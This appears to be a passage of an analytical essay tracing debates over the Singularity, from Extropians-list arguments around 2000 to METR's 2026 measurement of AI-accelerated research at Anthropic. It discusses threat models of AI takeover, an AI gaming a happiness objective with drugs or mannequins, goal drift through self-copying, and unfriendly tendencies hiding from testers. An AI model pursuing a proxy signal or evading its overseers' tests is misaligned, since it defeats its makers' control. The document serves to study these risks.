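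Leitl's own position had a serious weakness. Yudkowsky kept asking him for an alternative, and he admitted that he had no specific scenario. He wanted a ban, but people would have to enforce it, so it also required trusting someone. Leitl thought that anyone who wanted to change all the rules should have to prove that it was safe. Yudkowsky declined to play "burden-of-proof tennis", because he could just as well call a ban the change that needed proof. The best defence of the ban is that people could repeal it if they turned out to be wrong, whereas they could not recall a superintelligence. That favours Leitl, unless the delay would itself be deadly.

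### The people who "Get It"

Yudkowsky's view of whom he needed to work with makes Leitl's worry more concrete. In September 2000 Samantha Atkins, a sympathetic subscriber, told him that the leader of the greatest project in human history had to learn "damn fast" how to motivate people, and that others had to understand the project well enough to keep him from getting lynched or shut down. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only a small number of people, and that most of them would "Get It" on the first try. He expected the whole seed AI project to cost less than a large company had spent on fixing the year-2000 computer bug, though he added 41 minutes later that he might be "big-time wrong" about the cost.

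Atkins doubted that even Yudkowsky had got it on the first try, and she called this part of his thinking "dangerously immature". He replied that his job was to design the seed, and that if charm took too much time, he would stay in the basement and somebody else could be charming. His reasoning makes sense as a way to recruit staff. He estimated that bare information would win over 80% of people with enough ability and that "nicey-nice phrasing" would win over 85%, and he did not think the extra five points were worth a 300% increase in writing time.

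But Atkins was also asking how the group would discover its mistakes. Yudkowsky said he did listen to criticism, and that one colleague, Mitchell Porter, had correctly disagreed with him on a major issue at least twice. He thought Porter could do this because Porter understood "the pattern" and argued within it. Atkins observed that everyone on board seemed to have understood quickly, at least in hindsight, and that the pattern itself might have flaws. Yudkowsky thought the pattern was much less likely to be flawed than he was. He compared his circle to three fourteenth-century physicists, and an outsider with a rival theory to an alchemist who interrupts them.

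A group chosen like this can catch errors that its members disagree about, but it is poor at catching errors they share, as with the second team of reviewers in the example above. The physicists are a bad comparison because everyone now knows that they were right. A circle of alchemists would also have had a pattern that newcomers either saw or didn't. A year later Yudkowsky asked the list whether anyone could name one of his human failings, since he had "fewer than usual". It was to his credit that he asked, but he was also telling people that his design would keep his failings out of the AI, and he was poorly placed to judge how many he had.

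### Hibbard's case for democratic control

Leitl wanted regulation but never described any. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, eventually did. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) accused the Singularity Institute (SIAI) of ignoring politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable, and it relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard replied that history shows how dangerous it is to trust the good intentions of individuals.

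He expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs, and many of them to want AI to serve everyone. But he thought the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers", and that the companies and governments that owned these computers would give the AIs their own values, such as profit or military power. These owners could hire the researchers, buy their work or seize it. The institute's guidelines would not restrain them, because the guidelines did not strictly define words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken", and owners could define them to suit themselves. He believed that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could force such organisations to protect everybody's interests.

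Yudkowsky replied that history taught the same lesson about the good intentions and competence of governments. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, so the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly, so there was "nothing to fight over". Those who wanted an AI to make them rich would not understand enough to get one, and would kill themselves along with everyone else. He said he was "not for sale at any price", and he found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered such a beautiful art would use it for something "so small and mean".

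To accept the last remark, the public must assume that people with enough skill will also be good, which is the kind of trust Hibbard objected to. The argument about accidents is better, but it supports regulation as much as it opposes it. If an incompetent team can kill everyone by mistake, the public has more reason to stop that team. Yudkowsky's real doubt was whether officials could tell a competent team from an incompetent one. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He did not yet have a full specification of his own design, and he agreed that this was "alarming".

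He thought Hibbard's political proposals rested on the assumptions that AIs would be ordinary tools, that none would improve itself rapidly, and that a government worker could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard denied most of this. On the last point, he said that government workers already regulated the design and operation of nuclear power stations, and that nobody expected the job to be simple. He wanted the people who taught young AIs to be screened in the same way as people who control major weapons.

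Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the real disagreement was about speed, because a gradual approach leaves room for regulation and peer review that a hard takeoff does not. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. Goertzel was only partly right, because inspectors could visit a project before a hard takeoff began, even though officials would have no time to react afterward. Inspection would fail if a team could hide, which depends on how much hardware the team needs.

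Yudkowsky then set a challenge that, he said, had defeated every supporter of regulation so far. He asked Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, but on 29 May 2003 he sent a draft:

- Any machine that learns, and that can perform more than about 10^15 operations a second, must start with human happiness as its only goal. It would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, as experts in human behaviour had trained it to.
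- Every chip above a lower limit, set at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of that power, would stop working in large clusters unless it had an inspection certificate. Another option was to let only inspected data centres have such chips.
- The government would run its own safe AI project, like the wartime Manhattan Project. It would either forbid all others or license them and put inspectors inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that their work was safe.
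- Treaties would extend the rules to other countries, with an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Yudkowsky answered in less than two hours that the happiness rule would kill everyone. An AI could satisfy it with a drug that caused euphoria, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The rule would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people, and then it would be too late. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He said the happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. His reply misses the point, because an AI may know exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue the signal its makers trained it to pursue.

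Hibbard answered the challenge with a rule that would probably have made things worse, and the law would have imposed it on every project. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's low opinion of regulators. The numerical limit would not have lasted either, because a single AI chip can now exceed it. But the inspections, chip controls and treaties don't depend on the happiness rule, and a government could use them to enforce a better rule or stop a project. Publication also mattered, because it let a critic who did not share Hibbard's assumptions find the flaw the same day.

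In the same reply Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy", and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. Atkins had once warned Yudkowsky against relying on too few people, but she did not want to rely on everyone either. She wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard took this as contempt for ordinary people, and compared the institute's supporters to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

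Hibbard wanted voters to be able to remove the officials who supervised the AI, not to design it themselves, which weakens Atkins's point. That power is worth having even if democracy is fallible, because voters can correct a mistake at the next election. Yudkowsky's best answer is that a mistake with the first superintelligence might leave nobody to hold the next election. But a private team's mistake could do the same, and voters have no say over the team even before it makes one.

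Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, returned to the subject after the institute revised its account of Friendliness. As he read it, the new theory still advised people to ignore politics, which meant the institute had to build AI before anyone else. He thought it had little chance against Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did win, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison, as he said had happened to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. The new theory also allowed that the machine might find no common will in humanity and decline to create a superintelligence. Hibbard asked what would then stop somebody else from creating one. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the institute meant to take over the world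 before governments had time to react and, if not, how anyone but a government could enforce its design.

### If the builders are sincere and able

If the builders were sincere and had the talent to do what they promised, den Otter's objection would be much weaker. It rests on the assumptions that only his own survival counts and that nobody can predict what a Power will do. If the builders made an AI that reliably protected people, his only remaining complaint would be that he was not in charge. Everyone else could make the same complaint about him, so a society could not use it to decide anything.

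Hibbard assumed that powerful institutions would get control of the researchers' work and that elected governments could supervise it well. The researchers' sincerity would not prevent the first, because an owner or a government can take a design from an honest person. Yudkowsky said that he was not for sale, but added that he controlled only his own choices. Large companies with very expensive data centres now build the most capable AI systems, much as Hibbard expected. His second assumption is weaker, and his own draft counts against it. Even so, the institute, now called MIRI, now wants an international agreement that only governments could make.

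Leitl assumed that the decision could not be undone and that no human judgment was good enough for it. Taken literally, this rules out too much, because doing nothing is also a human decision that can have permanent results. A narrower version of the objection holds even if the builders are sincere and able. Other people cannot know that the builders are able until the machine is running, and the builders' own confidence is weak evidence of it. The builders would need to give outsiders a way to check the design and a chance to refuse it before switching the machine on. Leitl did not rule out that they might provide a way to check it. He told Yudkowsky that he saw value in research on Friendliness, especially if it produced a "waterproof argument", but that Yudkowsky was not making much sense so far.

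## The complaint that conjecture is presented as fact

Leitl had made a similar demand two years before he asked for a waterproof argument in 2002. In September 2000, after Yudkowsky compared a critic to an alchemist who interrupts physicists, Leitl replied "Blah blah blah." He complained that Yudkowsky was not answering technical criticism and was instead discussing his own mental abilities and those of his critics, with no evidence beyond some alleged SAT scores. Leitl wondered whether there was anything behind the project at all. "Show us the money," he wrote, asking Yudkowsky to vanish for a few months or a year and come back with something solid enough that venture capitalists would want to fund it.

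Leitl admitted that he too had sometimes talked about a big idea instead of working on it. He named none of the criticisms that had gone unanswered, so his message expresses impatience more than it refutes anything. His test is also awkward to apply. A working program would show that software can redesign itself, but Yudkowsky expected such a program to improve itself uncontrollably once it worked, so people who waited for the full demonstration would have their proof only when the superintelligence already existed. They could still ask for evidence on claims that anyone can check sooner, such as whether AI was making progress and whether it could speed up its own development.

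### Hanson's attempts to pin the claim down

Robin Hanson had tried to start such an examination in 1998 with *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too widely for anyone to test a single point, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

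Hanson doubted that faster processors bring faster progress. In the exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he pointed out that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Hal Finney, another subscriber, answered that computers might still be too weak to matter, and that problem-solving ability could grow with computing power once computers' combined power overtook that of human brains. Hanson replied that this might double the world's problem-solving ability every two years, which was perhaps still too slow for what Vinge described.

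Vinge then narrowed his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. Although he called betting on the possibilities "really foolish", he ranked a very hard takeoff among many small, linked computers first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon the change would come and how fast it would go, but was not willing to defend them.

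Vinge ranks "no Singularity" second, so he is not presenting the Singularity as a fact, and the crude form of the complaint does not apply to him. But few people would have disputed his two points. The dates and the speed made the idea alarming, and he did not defend them.

Hanson tried again in 2008, this time against Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

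Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, e-mail and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Even with tools years ahead of everyone else's, they had not become radically more productive at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

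Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He mainly stressed how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. A better mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers cleverer, but an AI that improves its own design becomes a cleverer designer. This is a real reason why AI might differ from Engelbart's team, but it is not an estimate of how strong the AI's loop would be, and Hanson was asking for a reason to believe it would be strong.

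### Little evidence, and who had to supply it

In June 2002 Finney interrupted a quarrel between Leitl and Yudkowsky to point out that both assumed AI would make significant progress fairly soon. He saw little evidence that AI was on a successful path. He mentioned the recent publicity about Cyc, a long effort to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and said he thought the project was failing massively. As far as he knew, no mainstream AI researcher had endorsed Yudkowsky's blueprint. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology or brain enhancement might cause severe trouble long before AI did.

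Finney judged the evidence of 2002 correctly. Neither Cyc nor the seed AI design led to today's most capable systems, which learn from enormous amounts of data. But a lack of evidence for one path was a poor guide to whether somebody would find another. His doubt counted equally against Leitl's alarm and Yudkowsky's plan.

Leitl and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Yudkowsky refused to play "burden-of-proof tennis", which was a poor excuse when it came to beliefs. Someone who says that AI will pass human level by a certain year should give reasons, and until then nobody has to believe it. But people can't suspend judgment about whether to build, because not building has consequences too. Suppose that, compared with not building, success would bring a gain G and disaster a loss L. Building is then a good bet only if the chance of disaster is below G/(G + L), which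 is 10% if the loss is nine times the gain.

Leitl's assumptions make L very large and the limit very low. Yudkowsky assumes that people who wait will probably die anyway and so have less to lose, which makes L smaller and the limit higher. Assigning the burden of proof to either of them would not have resolved that disagreement.

### The same complaint against the warners

By 2010 the Singularity Institute was mostly warning about AI, and Goertzel complained that its warnings presented conjecture as fact. He had held the title of Director of Research at the institute, and in 2008 it had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He wrote his post, which is on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, after commenters on his blog told him that creating an AGI without a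 proof that it would be friendly was equivalent to killing everybody.

Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the institute's view, which he summarised as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the idea, so he put one together from what its supporters said.

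| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but he was not convinced. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them. | He doubted it. Human values have changed over time, already take many forms, and seem fairly robust. |
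| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it. | Possible, with odds he could not estimate. He thought it very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected a gradual path to that point. |
| A hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably Friendly design would very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist. | He had no strong sense of the odds, which would depend on features that people had yet to discover through experiments. |

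He agreed that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. His answer on fragile values is the weakest of the four. Human values have changed among people who all have human brains and have to live with one another, so those changes are weak evidence of how a machine's values would change. His answer about how AI would develop is stronger, because capable AI arrived gradually, through a long series of models that the public could try, and no small team produced it overnight.

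Let t be the chance of a hard takeoff, and b the chance that a takeoff from an unproven design ends in disaster. The chance of disaster by this route is t × b, so it is "highly likely" only if both numbers are high. If t is 30% and b is 60%, the product is 18%. Goertzel fairly said that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. But 18% is still well above the 10% limit in the example above, so refuting "highly likely" is not enough to show that a builder should carry on. The calculation also leaves out disasters that need no hard takeoff, such as "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction, which worried Goertzel more.

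He also made bold claims, and gave no more evidence for them than the institute had given for its own. He suspected that advanced AGI was humanity's best hope of surviving the century, and was sure that people would not voluntarily halt technological progress. He told the commenter who had compared him to a perpetrator of the Holocaust, half joking, that anyone who avoided creating beneficial AGI was killing his grandmother.

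Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof covers mathematical objects, whereas real computers obey physical laws that scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knows how to define "safety" as an exact goal that a proof could use. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system on affordable hardware would have to be partly unpredictable. His sketched design, GOLEM, might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. Goertzel meant this as a reason to stop waiting for proofs, but someone who accepted the Scary Idea could take it as a reason never to build AGI. The institute has since moved much of the way toward that conclusion.

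Goertzel wanted researchers to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study how they behaved. Humanity would then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep watch. Companies have followed the first half of this plan by building AI assistants and programmers, but nobody has arranged the collective decision.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), the two sides also disagreed about what counts as good reasoning. Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, relied on what he called technical rationality, which combined the laws of logic, probability and decision theory with what psychologists know about human error. Goertzel replied that this method had no track record, and that the theorems behind it assume a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser answered that finite minds can approximate the ideal,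 and that science succeeded by approximating it better than faith or tradition did. Neither could settle a question about takeoff speed this way, because probability theory covers how to update an estimate but not where to start. Goertzel's own standards were uneven, since he thought parapsychologists had already gathered solid data for phenomena like precognition.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who had no AI project to protect, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (May 2012) why he would not recommend donating to the institute. He thought its scenario combined many specific assumptions, any of which could fail. He also thought that a machine built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, since a single error in the theory could be fatal. In his view the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that would display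 its answer, as Google Maps displays a route, instead of acting on it as an "agent" would. He noted that the institute had few endorsements from accomplished people and few ways of finding out if it was wrong.

Yudkowsky replied that no well-known thinkers had been proposing tool AI, so it was unfair to fault the institute for not rebutting it. He added that a tool able to find plans beyond human understanding would still be dangerous, because the people carrying out a plan could not tell a good one from a disastrous one. Muehlhauser accepted several of the criticisms of the institute's management and listed improvements. Karnofsky later came to think that AI risk mattered far more than he had believed, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation he went on to lead, gave the institute grants.

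Events have favoured Yudkowsky's view on tools, since companies want AI to do the work as well as describe it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on a single internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Karnofsky's objection about the lack of ways to discover a mistake was harder to answer, and answering it required data that nobody had in 2012.

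### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, directed the complaint at the intelligence explosion. He was willing to grant that AI might approach human intelligence, but he denied that anyone had given good reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth afterward that would leave machines as far above people as people are above mice.

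Ordinary exponential growth is usually too slow for that. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

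Growth like that can look real for a while. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters in 2026 instead expect the population to level off. Thorstad concluded that supporters must show that AI is growing this fast and will keep doing so across several orders of magnitude.

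His reason to expect a slowdown was that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put vastly more money and labour into research, the productivity of which fell eighteenfold.

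Simple arithmetic shows how much this proves about r, the factor by which the length of each step changes. Suppose each improvement makes the next one k times as hard and multiplies the available research effort by m. Then r is k/m, and an explosion occurs only if m stays above k. With chips, the pace held steady while the work became eighteen times as hard over about 21 doublings, so k was roughly 1.14 per doubling. Companies supplied the extra 14% of research effort by hiring and spending. If each doubling had automatically brought 20% more research effort, progress in chips would have accelerated.

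So harder ideas don't rule out an explosion, and for chips the threshold was low. For AI, k and m have to be measured. Thorstad was right that, in 2024, nobody had published figures good enough to justify confidence in an explosion. But the claim he disputes is stronger than the fear requires, since a machine doesn't have to surpass people as far as people surpass mice to be dangerous. One that plans and persuades somewhat better than any human, and runs in thousands of copies, might be enough.

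### What METR measured at Anthropic

For years outsiders could not observe any self-improvement loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explained that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gained inside access between August and October 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the current acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

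METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The researchers could include models that Anthropic had not released. They found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had not been increasing its training compute any faster than before, so they ruled that out as an explanation. They also studied code output and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen key people.

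Other figures from the company are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a doubling overall. If AI makes a share s of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes 1/(1 − s + s/12) times as fast, which equals 2 when s is about 55%. The remaining 45%, perhaps spent waiting for experiments or deciding what to try, would then limit the overall speed. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk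 report for relying on a small staff survey, partly because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR listed reasons why a factor of two could be too high. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and causes other than AI may have contributed more than the researchers assumed. The factor could also be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently. An index like this also has no natural unit. Ten points near the top may be a bigger or smaller gain in ability than ten points near the bottom, so twice the slope need not mean exactly twice the progress.

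The public can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

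A reader who asks to see the evidence is thus in a position similar to Leitl's, but in 2000 nobody outside Yudkowsky's circle had confirmed that any existed, whereas in 2026 a separate group, METR, examined it, disagreed internally about what it showed, and published a range. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

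METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. The company's August risk report had put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Critics usually accuse builders of exaggerating, but Anthropic's public statement, though literally defensible, made the speed-up sound smaller than its own staff thought it might be.

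Anthropic also estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that AI led 26% of its research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is a step on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and it means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas the company measured.

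The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking even if the exact numbers are imprecise. Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that no standard method exists for this measurement and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The 26% is also a share of the work, so if people still choose the experiments that matter most, Claude could account for much less than 26% of the progress.

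### Announcements that the Singularity has arrived

Some heads of AI companies have gone well beyond these figures. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collects their statements from 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the Singularity had been reached, a few weeks after Elon Musk said the same. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that humanity was in its "foothills". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as speculative and "made up".

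The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the people making the claim had defined "Singularity", and whether the claim is true depends on the definition. If the word means that AI is visibly speeding up its own development, METR's findings support the claim for at least one company. If it means greater-than-human intelligence together with a break in human affairs, the claim is premature. AI now outperforms people at some very hard tasks, and this year a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but people still direct most of Anthropic's research and human institutions still run the world. If it means that AI improves itself faster than people can keep up with, as The Week explains the term, Anthropic's own figures count against the claim, because humans remain part of every measured area of the work.

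Bostrom compared the Singularity to a black hole, where someone falling in passes the point of no return without noticing. If the comparison holds, nobody can confirm or rule out from evidence that the Singularity has already happened. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and said that using a current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

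Besides asking for definitions, Marcus predicted that no such moment would come this decade and said that people could shut the systems off if they wanted to. His prediction is based on no more measurement than Altman's announcement.

### From conjecture to measurement

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, made a more careful sceptical case. He divided the outlook of people who expect superintelligence soon into three forecasts: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any human, and those machines will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each forecast includes a direction, a speed and a scale of change. Williams was inclined to doubt the speed and scale, because extraordinary changes are rare and a forecaster should start by expecting none.

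He also acknowledged that he knew of no decisive argument against any of the three forecasts, and that even the strongest objections did not overturn their direction. Starting from a low estimate has also led to a bad error recently. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. The example shows that caution does not guarantee accuracy, though it does not show that every bold forecast about AI is sound.

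Researchers have now measured one part of the conjecture, the direction of progress. In 2002 Finney could fairly say that little evidence put AI on a successful path, but nobody can fairly say so today. In 2008 Hanson asked for a reason to think that a team could use its own tools to improve those tools unusually fast. Anthropic's researchers are now doing this, and METR found more of it than it had expected. Much like Thorstad, METR had reasoned that diminishing returns would make a marked acceleration surprising.

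No one has yet measured whether each AI advance speeds up the next. Suppose a given amount of progress took twelve months before October 2025 and takes six now. If the next equal advance also takes six months, AI has given research a single large boost and r has returned to 1. If it takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks, r is one half and Good's intelligence explosion is under way. A single doubling of the pace is consistent with both outcomes. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it said it was not confident in the result.

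That caution is easy to lose when others repeat the finding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if it comes this quickly, summed up the finding as "no clear bottlenecks in the way" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). He added that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks might still appear. METR has had the same trouble with its best-known measure, the "time horizon", which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In January, a researcher who helped develop the measure warned in METR (2026) that people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. Many mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone.

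The claims about the eventual outcome of building superintelligence have gained the least evidence. Nobody has observed a machine far more intelligent than people, so Yudkowsky's confidence in 1998 that it would be ethical and his present confidence that it would kill everyone both rest on argument. However fast a benchmark index rises, it doesn't show what goals such a machine would have.

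## Whether greater intelligence would bring benevolence

In 1999 Yudkowsky was willing to hurry because he expected a mature superintelligence to do what was right, whoever had built it. If greater intelligence does not bring benevolence, the builders have to make the machine benevolent themselves, and its safety depends on their skill. By autumn 2000 the subscribers were arguing about this directly, and their writing contains versions of most of the later arguments on both sides.

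### The thread of September 2000

A subscriber writing as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly, and thought that an AI would probably find people unworthy of its time and resent their attempts to exploit it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that a human would feel that way because evolution equipped humans to notice cheats and avoid exploitation. Michael Lorrey thought that a machine made by humans would still be a product of evolution, and that it would help people in exchange for processing power and autonomy. Yudkowsky answered that a machine made by evolved beings need not behave like them, and that Lorrey had assumed the AI would want independence without explaining where that desire would come from.

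The same reasoning implies that an AI would not be benevolent by default. Jon Reeves asked why an AI would be unfriendly, since killing several billion people takes time and energy, and suggested that most intelligent beings value diversity. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would have no motive to kill anyone, but said the danger was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and "use us for spare parts". He also asked how the goal of diversity was supposed to get into an arbitrary piece of source code. Friendliness, he argued, could be there because the programmers had put it there.

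Two days earlier he had reasoned less strictly, writing that if all final goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". But doing what people ask is also a goal, and an AI without it has no more reason to obey than to value diversity. Hal Finney raised this difficulty in an exchange that Yudkowsky quotes. He wrote that choosing requires a way of ranking the options, so choosing one's own goals is like proving one's own axioms. Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?" His reply assumes that the programmers know which goals to give the AI and how to do so.

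Eugen Leitl (2000) treated friendliness as a matter of game theory, in which agents come to cooperate when they meet repeatedly, can recognise one another, and gain more together than apart. He argued that a superintelligence would gain nothing measurable from people, just as people gain nothing from an ant colony a few streets away, so it would be hostile to them or ignore them. J. R. Molloy objected that clever poor people often work for stupid rich ones. Leitl replied, "Do you work for rabbits?" His argument shows that trade would not protect people, but it does not rule out an AI that cares about them anyway. People feed stray cats without gaining from it.

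Molloy proposed to breed such an AI. Programmers would make millions of AIs, let them compete to reproduce, and delete any that seemed unfriendly. Leitl replied that nobody could supervise a billion AIs or certify how they would behave in every situation, and that a bad tendency might stay hidden until later. He also pointed out that only the first AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop would count, and asked Molloy why that one should stay friendly. If 1% of a million AIs were dangerous and testing caught 99.9% of those, ten dangerous ones would survive, and the breeders would not know which ones they were.

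### Whether evolution would return

Leitl was pessimistic mainly because he thought competition would change whatever goals the first AI had. He expected it to spread mutated copies of itself through the world's computers. Copying is much faster than building new machines, so the copies would soon run short of room. A program that doubled every hour would fill a billion machines in 30 hours. Leitl expected the less fit copies to disappear. Another contributor, Weisgerber (2000), stated the general rule that replication, mutation and limited resources produce evolution in any physical system, because the result is mathematical.

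Yudkowsky asked Leitl what goal would lead an AI to split into competing species. He argued that splitting would not help the AI to be friendly, to survive, to be happy, or to bring about any particular state of the world, so only an AI that wanted to reproduce and diversify to its own detriment would do it. Leitl answered that splitting happens as soon as something copies itself imperfectly and resources are limited, whether or not anyone wants it.

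Leitl was right about how evolution works, so the dispute depends on how "imperfectly" an AI would copy itself. If each copy has a chance e of altering the goals, a line of n successive copies keeps them with probability (1 − e)^n. A line of a thousand copies has a 37% chance of keeping its goals if e is one in a thousand, and a 99.9999% chance if e is one in a billion. Computers can copy a file exactly and check the result, so an AI trying to copy itself faithfully could make e very small. Keeping the goals intact through a redesign is harder, because every new version differs from the last on purpose. Leitl (2000) had this in mind when he wrote that if an AI keeps rewriting itself, Darwin "really really wants to come in through every back door". One altered line that spread faster than the others would eventually outnumber them, unless the others noticed it in time and stopped it.

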